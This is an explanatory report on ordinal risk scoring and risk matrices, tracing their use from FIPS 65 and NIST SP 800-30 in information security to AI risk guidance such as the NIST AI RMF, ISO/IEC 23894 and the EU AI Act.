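# Ordinal risk scoring in AI risk management and its roots in information-security standards

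## How a risk score is made

Ordinal risk scoring is a method for judging how serious a risk is without measuring it. An assessor picks one level for how likely a harmful event is and another for how much harm it would do. A grid or formula then combines the two levels into a single result, such as a number, a word like "High" or a coloured cell. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) lists research projects, military options, terrorist threats and faults in accounting systems among the things people rank this way. According to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, Australia's non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, must carry out an impact assessment for AI uses within the scope of government policy, and that assessment includes ratings of this kind.

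In this report, likelihood is how probable a harmful event is within a stated period, whether expressed as a level, a range or a number. Severity is how much harm the event would do; Australian guidance calls it consequence, and security standards call it impact. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood levels on one side and severity levels on the other. The risk score is the number or level that results from combining the two ratings.

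### From a hazard to a decision

Wall traces the reasoning behind the method to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the outcome would be. The assessor answers these questions in the same order, combines the answers, ranks the results and decides what to do.

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), includes a worked risk assessment of a chatbot that answers a shop's customers. External contractors wrote the report, and the EDPB notes that their views are not necessarily its official position. In the scenario, customers log in and give a name, an email address and some preferences. The software fetches more details from the shop's customer database, and a language model in the cloud writes the reply.

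The assessor first describes the hazard as a specific event, because "privacy" alone is too vague to rate. One example is "Within the next year, the chatbot shows customers' addresses and orders to other customers." This description identifies who would be harmed, and someone can check for the mechanism, in which the software fetches the wrong records and the model repeats them.

The next step is to rate likelihood, which means little without a time period. *Special Publication 800-30*, a guide to security risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties likelihood to a time frame such as the next six months or the next year. Suppose the shop's team considers its database filters and leaks elsewhere, then picks "Possible". The contractors used a more elaborate method. They scored seven criteria from 1 to 4, including how often people use the system,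 whether comparable systems have failed and how well trained the operators are. For a data breach, the scores were 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The average was 2.14, which fell in the "Low" range of 1.6 to 2.5. The contractors call the scores fictitious, so they illustrate the procedure but are not evidence about real chatbots.

For severity, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) refers Australian officials to a table that describes five levels in words. On access to government services, for instance, the agency's *Appendix* puts brief inconvenience from minor technical faults under "Insignificant" and limited, reversible difficulties under "Minor". The shop's team picks "Major" because home addresses are at stake. The contractors again used a set of criteria, this time eleven. The average score for a data breach was 2.27,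 which would have meant "Limited" harm. But they had made seven of the criteria "stoppers", which means the highest score among those seven sets the level regardless of the average. This raised the rating to "Significant".

The team then looks up its pair of ratings in the grid below, which comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The numbers in brackets are a common addition and are not in the original.

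| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Severe (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (4) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (3) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (2) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (1) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Australian grid rates the leak, which is Possible and Major, "High". Many organisations calculate a score instead of looking up the rating. Wall found that they most often multiply the two ratings, which gives the leak 3 × 4 = 12. A US Army matrix that he reproduces weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4. Different rules can rank the same risks differently. Multiplication also gives 12 to a risk that is Likely and Moderate, but the Australian grid rates that risk only "Medium".

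The team rates the chatbot's other hazards in the same way and sorts the list. Wrong answers about refunds might be Likely and Minor (8, Medium), and a layout that screen readers cannot handle might be Unlikely and Moderate (6, Medium). The leak ranks first, and the other two are both Medium, so only their numbers separate them. Sometimes every hazard on a list ties. The contractors rated eight hazards for their chatbot and put all eight in the same cell of their four-by-four matrix, Low probability with Significant severity, for a result of "High".

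The last step is to decide how to respond to the risk. NIST lists five options: accept it, avoid it, mitigate it, share it or transfer it. The contractors ruled out accepting the risk, judged that avoiding it was impractical and transferring it infeasible, and so chose to mitigate it. After accounting for encryption, access controls and other measures, they lowered the severity to "Limited", but the result fell only to "Medium", still above what their imaginary shop would accept. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the level before new controls the inherent risk and the level after them the residual risk. If the shop's team adds a filter that checks every record against the customer who has logged in, it might re-rate the leak as Unlikely (2) and Major (4), for a score of 8, which is Medium. The shop must then decide whether Medium is acceptable, since the grid doesn't determine that.

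### What each kind of scale allows

The valid uses of the numbers 1 to 5 in such a grid depend on the kind of scale they belong to. The usual classification of scales comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and its members still disagreed when it issued its final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the dispute was about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and he classified scales by how freely the numerals can be changed without losing the information the scale carries.

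The numerals on a nominal scale are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. Swapping two of them loses no information, and the only sensible statistics are counts and the most common class. A risk register that codes privacy hazards as 1 and security hazards as 2 uses a nominal scale.

An ordinal scale puts its categories in order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the size of the gap between two numbers has no meaning. Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. Medians and percentiles are valid on such a scale, but strictly speaking, means and standard deviations are not. The scales from "Rare" to "Almost certain" and from "Insignificant" to "Severe" are both ordinal.

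Interval scales, such as Celsius, have equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Differences and averages are meaningful on these scales, but ratios are not. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C convert to 68°F and 50°F, which do not have that ratio. Ratio scales have equal steps and a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one value is twice another. Length, weight and counts use ratio scales, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, also includes probabilities.

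The principle behind the list, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, is to use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. For example, suppose three assessors rate hazard A at 3, 3 and 3, and hazard B at 1, 2 and 5. The mean is 3 for A and 2.67 for B, so A ranks higher. Renumbering the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a doubling sequence that Krisper includes among the variants for such scales, preserves their order and changes no assessor's judgment. But the mean is now 4 for A and 6.33 for B, so B ranks higher. The medians rank A higher under both numberings.

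Although it broke his own rule, Stevens thought that averaging ordinal data often leads to "fruitful results" and saw little use in outlawing it. He warned, however, that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Some statisticians reject the whole typology as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users have never dealt with the early criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. Whoever is right, it still matters for a risk matrix how unequal the steps are. The averages in the EDPB example do little damage if "Major" is a little worse than "Moderate", but they may do a great deal if it is a hundred times worse. Multiplying two ratings requires a stronger assumption than averaging does, because the ratios between ratings must be meaningful, and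 the products can rank risks in the wrong order.

### Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative assessment

NIST distinguishes three approaches to assessing risk, which differ in what their results mean to someone who did not take part in the assessment. A qualitative assessment uses non-numerical levels, as in "The leak is a High risk." Decision makers understand such results easily, but having so few levels makes it hard to rank risks, and different experts may give very different ratings unless each level has a clear definition or good examples. NIST recommends that assessors write down the reasons for a rating so that others can repeat it. The Digital Transformation Agency likewise tells officials to explain every rating they give.

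A semi-quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning does not carry over to other contexts. The leak's score of 12 ranks it above a risk scored 8 in the same exercise, but it cannot be compared with a 12 from another company's matrix. NIST gives an example with five bins, running from 0–15 to 86–100, and sees in them some of the benefits of both numbers and words. It notes that risks scored 70 and 71 differ only slightly although they fall in different bins, while the difference between 36 and 70 is considerable even though they share one. This advice is sound only if distances on the scale are meaningful, which would make the scale closer to interval than to ordinal. Krisper argues that such numbers usually cannot be read this way because they are placeholders for labels. Replacing the words "high" and "low" with 3 and 1 does not make multiplying them any more valid.

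A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as dollars, deaths or a probability per year. Wall contrasts this with the matrix using the example of earthquake damage to infrastructure over twenty years. With a matrix, experts only choose one of five likelihood levels and one of four severity levels. In a quantitative assessment, geologists supply the average number and size of earthquakes, engineers and insurers supply a model of the damage from an earthquake of a given size, and a simulation combines the two many times to produce a distribution showing how often each total cost occurs. This distribution does not settle the decision, because people differ in how much they mind a loss. Under the preferences Wall assumes, the risk is significant if the decision maker counts any cost above 20 as a loss, but not if that threshold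 is above about 27.8.

According to NIST, quantitative results are best for comparing the costs and benefits of different risk responses, but they take expert time and sometimes special tools, and they lose much of their rigour when they contain a hidden subjective guess. People also mix the approaches in practice. The contractors who rated their chatbot with ordinal levels also set quantitative limits for it, such as requiring that attempts to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set succeed less than 1% of the time.

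### Expected harm

A risk score most resembles expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, both in real units. EDPB guidance writes the general formula as "Risk = Probability x Severity". That multiplication has its ordinary meaning only if probability and severity are both measured on ratio scales.

In an invented example, the fault in the shop's chatbot has a 40% chance of exposing the records of 2,500 customers within a year. The expected harm is 0.4 × 2,500 = 1,000 exposed records a year. This is an average over many such years, since in any single year either no records leak or 2,500 do. A filter that cuts the chance to 10% lowers the expected harm to 250 records a year. If the filter costs €15,000 a year, the shop pays €20 for each exposure it avoids, and it can compare that price with other things it might do for its customers.

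The same change lowered the score from 12 to 8, a drop of one third, while the expected harm fell by three quarters. The shop cannot tell from the score whether four points are worth €15,000. However, scoring was much easier for the team because nobody had to justify the 40%. Where the evidence is poor, a precise probability may be no better founded than the word "Possible".

### The questions for AI

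A government grid and a contractors' worked example show that people do score AI risks in this way. They do not show how much AI guidance relies on such scores, which a standard, a law or a company's own framework may require, permit or omit. Inherent risk, residual risk and the list of responses are all familiar from information security, which raises the question of how far AI risk management took the practice from there. It is also unclear whether these scores can rank a catastrophe or an event that has never happened, since there are no past cases to anchor the likelihood and one short list of levels has to cover everything from a brief inconvenience to the deaths of a great many people.

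## How information-security standards came to score risk

Early US government guides to computer security expressed risk in dollars. In 1974, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*, which had a section on annual loss expectancy, the amount an organisation should expect to lose in an average year. "Automatic data processing" was the government's term for computing. *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (Reed, 1977) gave federal agencies an interim technique for estimating this loss. In 1979, the Bureau published FIPS 65, *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, which it based on the work of Robert H. Courtney Jr. of IBM.

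### Annual loss in dollars

The Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to analyse the risks to their computer systems so that they would choose safeguards worth the money. The National Bureau of Standards offered FIPS 65 as one way to do this, but declined to impose a single method because it thought risk analysis was still evolving.

Under FIPS 65, a team from departments such as computing, internal audit and physical security goes through the agency's data files or applications. For each harmful event, the team estimates the damage in dollars and how many times a year the event happens. It rounds both estimates to a power of ten and gives each an index from 1 to 8.

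| Index | Damage per event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | Once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | Once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | Once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | Once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | Once a day |
| 7 | $10,000,000 | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100,000,000 | 100 times a day |

If i is the index for damage and f the index for frequency, then:

- damage per event = 10^i dollars
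- events per year = 10^(f − 3) / 3
- annual loss = 10^(i + f − 3) / 3 dollars

The formula fits the table. An f of 3 gives a third of an event per year, or one every three years, and an f of 6 gives 333 per year, or nearly one a day. A $100,000 event that happens once in three years therefore costs 10^5 / 3, or about $33,000 a year, which the Bureau's lookup table rounds to $30,000.

These indices resemble the 1-to-5 ratings in a modern risk matrix, but they are logarithms of real quantities. Each step multiplies the damage or the frequency by about ten, so the steps are equal and adding two indices is equivalent to multiplying dollars by events. For example, a $10 million loss once in 300 years (7 and 1) and a $1,000 loss every ten days (3 and 5) both have indices that add up to 8 and cost about $33,000 a year. Multiplying the indices instead would give 7 and 15, which would wrongly make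 the second risk appear more than twice as large.

This method is convenient, but its estimates are coarse. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change each estimate by a factor of about three, so the annual loss can be off by a factor of ten even if the original estimates were reasonable. The Bureau considered this accurate enough in most cases. It saw no significant difference between $110,000 and $145,000 in damage, and the team could refine important estimates when it chose safeguards.

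The Bureau knew that some methods used abstract symbols for impact. It preferred dollars because courts already use money to compensate people for mental anguish as well as physical damage, and because a dollar figure can be used directly in a budget. The team therefore had to assign a dollar value to harms such as a career ruined by leaked data or the suffering caused by a late annuity cheque. The Bureau thought people find this easier in powers of ten than in exact figures.

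The Bureau recommended common sense for events with no history. Its example is a payment system in which an employee could redirect cheques by changing a recipient's address, with little risk of detection. Between 100 and 1,000 people might know this. The Bureau reasoned that such a fraud would happen much more often than once in 30 years and probably much less often than once in ten days, so it had to choose between once in three years and once in 100 days. It would choose the lower frequency if one or two hundred people knew, and the higher if the number was nearer a thousand or if managers tolerated some dishonesty. The frequency is a guess, but readers can see its effect on the result, since moving from the lower frequency to the higher multiplies the annual loss by ten.

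### Ranked levels in military safety

Weapons-safety engineers were already sorting hazards into ranked categories. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, issued in July 1969, classified hazards by severity. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced that edition and introduced categories for how often a hazard would occur. Military safety was therefore using both dimensions of a risk matrix, severity and frequency, two years before FIPS 65, so the practice did not originate in information security.

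Unlike the security guides, the military's later versions also avoid multiplying ratings. The current standard numbers its severity categories from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible) and gives letters to its probability levels, starting with A for Frequent. An assessor records a hazard as a code such as 3D, which cannot be multiplied, and looks it up in a matrix to find whether the risk is High, Serious, Medium or Low. Earlier practice was looser and used risk values from 1 to 20.

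### Multiplying the levels

NIST published its own matrix in 2002, in the first edition of Special Publication 800-30, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002). The guide divides a risk assessment into nine steps, and the fifth, sixth and seventh produce a score. The assessor considers one weakness in the system at a time, paired with one person or event that might exploit it.

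Likelihood is rated High if the attacker is highly motivated and capable and the controls do not work, Medium if controls may get in the way, and Low if the attacker lacks motivation or ability, or if the controls largely prevent the attack. None of the definitions includes a time period or a frequency.

Impact also has three levels. Low covers the loss of some assets or a noticeable effect on the organisation's mission, reputation or interests. Medium covers costly losses and human injury, and High covers very costly losses, serious injury and death. Stoneburner and colleagues accepted that organisations can measure some losses, such as lost revenue and the cost of repairs, but thought that others, such as a fall in public confidence, have no specific unit. Because their guide had to suit every kind of organisation, they defined only the ranked levels. They acknowledged that ranked impacts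 make it difficult to compare the costs and benefits of a safeguard, a comparison that had been the whole purpose of FIPS 65.

The assessor then turns the levels into numbers and multiplies them.

| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10, Low | 50, Medium | 100, High |
| Medium (0.5) | 5, Low | 25, Medium | 50, Medium |
| Low (0.1) | 1, Low | 5, Low | 10, Low |

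A score above 50 is High, above 10 and up to 50 is Medium, and from 1 to 10 is Low. Only one of the nine cells is High, and five are Low, including the cell for an unlikely event with the worst impact. An attack that could kill someone scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 if its likelihood is Low, the same as a highly likely attack in which the organisation loses some minor equipment.

The numbers make these results look more rigorous than they are. Stoneburner and colleagues introduced the values as examples and admitted that the resulting levels may be subjective. They called 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 probabilities, but a motivated attacker and weak controls do not make an attack certain, as 1.0 implies, and the 0.1 for "Low" has to cover everything from one chance in ten to one in a billion. Four of the nine products fall exactly on the edge of a band, two at 10 and two at 50, so a slight change in the values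 can change the risk level. If High impact were 101 instead of 100, the unlikely fatal attack would score 10.1 and become Medium.

Whether a risk is scored Low or Medium affects what managers have to do. For a High risk, the organisation may keep an existing system running but must put a plan for corrective action in place as soon as possible. For a Medium risk, it must draw up a plan within a reasonable time. For a Low risk, the official who authorises the system decides whether correction is necessary and may accept the risk. An official could therefore follow the guide and leave uncorrected a risk of death that had a one-in-ten likelihood by the guide's own numbers. The score would not have distinguished that risk from the loss of minor equipment.

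Stoneburner and colleagues allowed larger grids, with four or five levels on each side, and suggested that a "Very High" risk might justify shutting a system down. They also let assessors set aside risks that scored below 1, provided that they recorded these risks and reviewed them at the next assessment.

### Lookup tables in place of the product

NIST withdrew the 2002 guide in September 2012 and replaced it with Revision 1. Stoneburner was in the working group that wrote the revision, along with people from the defence and intelligence agencies. The revision has five levels, from Very Low to Very High, and its example tables no longer use multiplication. The assessor first rates how likely an attack or accident is, then how likely it is to do harm if it happens. One table combines these two ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with the impact to give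 the level of risk. This procedure scores whole events. Security teams have a separate, longer formula for individual software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

Each level also has a range of numbers. The bins that separate scores of 70 and 71 are only an illustration in NIST's discussion of semi-quantitative methods. The working tables use different ranges:

| Level | Range | Single value |
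|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | 10 |
| High | 80–95 | 8 |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 |
| Very Low | 0–4 | 0 |

On this scale, 70 and 71 are both Moderate, but other close scores still fall in different levels, such as 79 (Moderate) and 80 (High). Moderate also covers more than half of the scale, so risks scored 22 and 78 share a level. In an appendix on setting priorities, NIST gives 78, 82 and 83 as an example of similar scores, though the first is Moderate and the other two are High. NIST warns that a borderline risk must go into one bin or the other, and that the choice could significantly affect priorities. For risks that cluster together, it advises asking further questions, such as whether the harm would be immediate, whether it could happen more than once, and whether one event would set off others.

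The ranges cannot be percentages, although they look like them. For accidents, NIST pairs each level with a frequency: more than 100 times a year is Very High, 10 to 100 times is High, 1 to 10 times is Moderate, less than once a year is Low, and less than once in ten years is Very Low. An accident that happens five times in an average year is almost certain to happen in any given year, yet NIST rates its likelihood as Moderate, with a value between 21 and 79. The accident levels are closer to the powers of ten in FIPS 65, but FIPS 65 went down to once in 300 years, while Revision 1 gives the same likelihood level to an accident expected every eleven years and one expected every million years. For attacks, NIST gives only phrases such as "highly likely", without frequencies.

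The table for the final risk level gives more weight to serious harm than the 2002 matrix did. Five of its 25 cells are High or Very High, and it never rates a risk above its impact, so frequent trivial losses get the lowest rating. An event with Very High impact, which means multiple severe or catastrophic effects, is a Moderate risk when its overall likelihood is Low, but only a Low risk when its overall likelihood is Very Low. NIST describes a Low risk as one where the event could be expected to have a "limited adverse effect", which is an odd description of an event with such effects. It makes sense only if "expected" already accounts for the event's low probability.

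### The dispute over Table G-5

The best-known objection to Revision 1 concerns Table G-5, which combines the two likelihoods. In the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, Jack Jones argues that the table breaks a basic rule of logic. He ends by recommending Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a rival method that the institute promotes. The Open Group, an industry standards body, lists him among the developers of earlier versions of its risk analysis standard. He has an interest in the outcome, but readers can check his argument against the table, shown here with its five levels shortened to VL (Very Low), L, M, H and VH (Very High).

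| How likely the event is | Harm if it happens: VL | L | M | H | VH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VH | L | M | H | VH | VH |
| H | L | M | M | H | **VH** |
| M | L | L | M | M | **H** |
| L | VL | L | L | **M** | **M** |
| VL | VL | VL | **L** | **L** | **L** |

Jones's example is a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website until it stops working. Suppose the chance of an attack is Moderate, and the chance that it would succeed is Very High, or almost certain, because the site is so outdated. The table then rates the overall likelihood of an outage as High. But this kind of outage requires an attack, so it cannot be more likely than the attack itself. The same error occurs in all seven bold cells.

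He proposes a replacement table, which he calculated by treating the ranges as percentages and multiplying them. In his example, multiplying 21–79% by 96–100% gives a range of about 20% to 79%. The midpoint is about 50%, so the answer is Moderate.

Jones also thinks that a Moderate chance of attack and a Very Low chance of success should give a Very Low overall likelihood, where NIST's table has Low. This complaint is weaker because Jones treats "Moderate" as the chance of a single event, while NIST's frequencies for accidents define it as one to ten events a year. If each of ten events has a 4% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Repetition can therefore raise the overall likelihood above the chance of harm from one event, but it cannot produce more outages than attacks, so it does not justify the seven cells in bold.

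NIST explains in a footnote that likelihood in the guide is a "likelihood score", which assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgment, and not likelihood in the strict statistical sense. Jones replies that people also use evidence and judgment to estimate strict probabilities, and that a scale from 0 to 100 encourages readers to treat the score as a probability. The footnote would answer his criticism only if "Moderate" meant one thing for attacks and another for overall likelihood. He asks what the second scale would be in that case, and how anyone is supposed to explain it to an executive.

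Richard Goyette defended NIST's table in the comments on Jones's article, and Jones responded in the FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*. According to Jones, Goyette described a case where an assessor has to consider how capable the attackers are, whether equipment is shielded against leaking signals, and whether the signals are encrypted. Goyette thought any method based on strict likelihood alone would get such a case wrong, and an experienced assessor's gut feeling would do better. He also objected that Jones assumes a dependency between the two sides of the table.

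Jones accepts that he assumes a relationship between the two ratings, and asks what the table is for if they are unrelated. He also says that experts consider exactly the same factors when they estimate a probability as when they choose a rating. He would start them with an absurdly wide range, from one attack in a million years to a million attacks a year, and have them narrow it until they were 90% confident that the answer lay inside. A simulation would then combine that range with another for the chance of success. Where the experts know little, the range stays wide, and the decision maker can see that. This answers Goyette's worry about missing data reasonably well, although it relies on experts judging their own confidence well. Relying on gut feeling for the two inputs does not justify a table that combines them incorrectly.

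Jones also complains, with some overstatement, that the ratings have no time frame. The phrases NIST uses for attacks have none, but its levels for accidents are frequencies per year, and NIST tells assessors to make the time element explicit whichever scale they choose.

Table G-5's answer is also hard to defend as the right one because NIST's main text lets an organisation choose how to combine the two likelihoods. It can take the higher, take the lower, use only one of them, calculate a weighted average or invent another rule, as long as the rule is explicit. In Jones's example, three of these rules give different answers: taking the lower rating gives Moderate, taking the higher gives Very High, and a simple average of NIST's values for the two levels, 5 and 10, is 7.5, which is closest to High. Of the three, only taking the lower rating keeps the result within the limit that Jones describes.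 The choice of rule can also change the final risk rating. If the outage would have a High impact, a Moderate likelihood makes the risk Moderate and a High likelihood makes it High.

Correcting Table G-5 without also correcting the final table would give rare disasters less attention. Suppose an accident has a Very Low likelihood but is almost certain to do catastrophic harm if it happens. Table G-5 raises the overall likelihood to Low, and a Very High impact then makes the risk Moderate. Under Jones's multiplication, the likelihood stays at Very Low, so the final table makes the risk Low. His logic is better, but NIST's mistake happens to offset the final table's tendency to underrate rare catastrophes.

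As of March 2026, the latest edition of the guide listed by NIST was from September 2012, so Table G-5 was still part of NIST's current guidance.

### What the standards require

These grids were never compulsory for users of the guides. Stoneburner and colleagues said their guidelines were not mandatory, and in Revision 1 NIST allows organisations "maximum flexibility" in how they assess risk. NIST calls its tables a starting point and says no single model can suit everyone. It also warns that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement.

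Federal Information Processing Standards bind US agencies, and one of them, FIPS 199, grades information systems without rating likelihood. An agency decides whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST cites this as an example of worst-case analysis by the "high water mark", where the highest rating sets the level. The "stoppers" in the chatbot assessment work in much the same way. NIST adds that even a worst-case estimate can be too low if several risks materialise together or the same one keeps recurring.

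ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, also lets organisations choose how they assess risk. To be certified, an organisation must set criteria for accepting risks, assess each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, and determine its level. Repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results. The standard does not require a matrix, a five-point scale or the multiplication of scores. ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance, includes example scales and matrices in an annex, but an organisation can use a different method and still meet ISO/IEC 27001.

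## What general AI risk standards ask for

Most general AI risk standards, which cover any kind of AI system in any industry, let organisations choose how to rate risk, as ISO/IEC 27001 does. NIST gives multiplying impact by likelihood as an example. The international AI standards and the European Union's AI Act require judgments about harm and its likelihood but do not prescribe a score. Saudi Arabia's national framework, by contrast, includes its own risk matrix and a rule for multiplying the ratings.

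### Definitions of risk

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. The framework's first chapter, *Framing Risk*, defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. For harmful events, NIST calls risk a function of how much harm would follow and how likely the event is. Under this definition, the function could be a product, a lookup table, or a rule that takes the higher of two ratings.

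The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines risk in much the same way. Under Article 3, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the article does not specify how to combine them.

ISO 31000, the international guideline for managing risks of every kind, starts instead from the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and mentions likelihood only in a note on how people usually express risk. A company could meet all of its objectives while its software harms people who aren't its customers. ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk, builds on ISO 31000 and addresses this problem by adding consequences for individuals and societies to those for the organisation. NIST and the EU had less to add because both started with harm to people. NIST also counts harm to communities,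 the environment and the planet.

### From likelihood and magnitude to a score

NIST's AI RMF groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Map 5.1 in the *AI RMF Core* (2023) comes closest to a risk rating. Under it, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, including beneficial ones. The evidence NIST lists is expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team and "other data". Most of this evidence comes from what AI systems have already done, so it suits a shop's chatbot much better than a hazard with no precedent.

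Map 5.1 has no levels, bands or grid, so the shop's team could meet the recommendation by writing either "Possible, Major" for the leak or "a 40% chance of exposing 2,500 customers' records within a year".

Organisations that follow the framework do need a quick way to rank risks. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses its metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks", so it needs a rough ranking before it has measured anything. Under Manage 1.2, it then prioritises risks for treatment based on impact, likelihood and available resources. A matrix is an obvious way to produce this ranking, and an organisation that already has one for its other risks will probably use it.

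NIST mentions scoring in the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions. Under Govern 1.3, which concerns how much risk management a system needs, NIST's *Govern* calls it "typical" to multiply impact by likelihood, or combine them qualitatively, and place the resulting score on a scale. It gives the formula as an approximation, "risk ≈ impact x likelihood". The scale may have red, amber and green levels, or it "may entail simulations or econometric approaches".

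Govern 1.3 allows nearly the whole range from qualitative to quantitative assessment. A bank could follow it by marking its loan-screening software amber after a short meeting, or by simulating thousands of years of lending decisions to estimate how many applicants the software would wrongly refuse.

The Playbook still favours scoring. In it, NIST suggests a policy for measuring a system's overall risk, for example by multiplication, and uniform risk scales for all of an organisation's AI systems. NIST adds that the fullest approaches give every model a risk level. But Map 5.1 concerns single impacts, a system usually has many, and Govern 1.3 has no rule for combining them. An organisation that has rated eight impacts must still decide whether the worst one sets the system's level, as in the "high water mark" rule for federal information systems, or whether several moderate risks can add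 up to a high one.

NIST describes the Playbook as voluntary, like the framework, and lets users pick the suggestions that suit them.

NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* in August 2026, according to the framework's web page, and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). Those changes affect which harms the framework mentions but not its definition of risk. The new edition may also have a new name, because a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

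### NIST's warnings about measurement

NIST cautions that being unable to measure an AI risk properly does not mean the risk is either high or low. An ordinary matrix has no place for such a risk, because every cell stands for a specific likelihood and impact level. An assessor who has no idea how likely an event is will probably choose a level near the middle, and the entry will look the same as one based on good evidence of a middling likelihood. In Measure 1.1, NIST tells organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. A team that follows this would keep a separate list of unrated risks beside its matrix.

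Several of the other warnings also apply to scores:

- A developer and the company that deploys its model may use different risk metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own, so a supplier's score may mean little to its customers.
- Measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. A rating therefore has a date and a setting, which a coloured cell does not show.
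- A system that replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison. If software that screens benefit claims gets a "High" for wrongful refusals, the rating alone does not tell managers whether the clerks it replaces made more mistakes or fewer.

NIST also warns that measurement approaches can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance", and that people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways. These are fair criticisms of risk matrices, but NIST makes them about measurement in general. A developer can also game a percentage, for instance by training a model on the questions in a test. The warnings are a good reason to record the evidence behind any measurement, but they don't show that a simulation would do better than a matrix.

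### Stopping and accepting without a score

An organisation can follow one recommendation in the AI RMF without scoring risk. NIST recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risk, until people can manage the risk sufficiently. It gives three examples of when this applies: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

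Under NIST's rule in the last example, the presence of a catastrophic risk is enough reason to stop, even if the developer rates it as unlikely. If the developer multiplied likelihood by severity instead, a low likelihood rating could bring the result down to an acceptable level.

It is hard to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present". If any chance above zero counts, the rule would stop a great deal of AI development, since hardly anyone can rule out every way a capable model could lead to disaster. If the chance has to be substantial, the developer needs a threshold, and the framework doesn't provide one. A developer could also avoid the rule by concluding, without any outsider having to agree, that its system poses no catastrophic risk. NIST declines to set levels of acceptable risk and acknowledges that where people cannot settle them, a risk management framework may not yet be "readily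 applicable".

The AI Act also works largely without scores. It lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Companies therefore do not rate likelihood and severity to place their systems in the Act's risk categories. Software that filters job applications will normally be high-risk because recruitment is on the list, even if its maker would rate every hazard "Low". The Act makes exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

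Once a system is in the high-risk category, Article 9 applies. The provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate further risks that appear in data from the system's use after its release
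4. adopt measures to address the risks.

The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, so estimating a risk involves both. A provider could use a matrix for this, but Article 9 does not require one or set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with their own code of practice.

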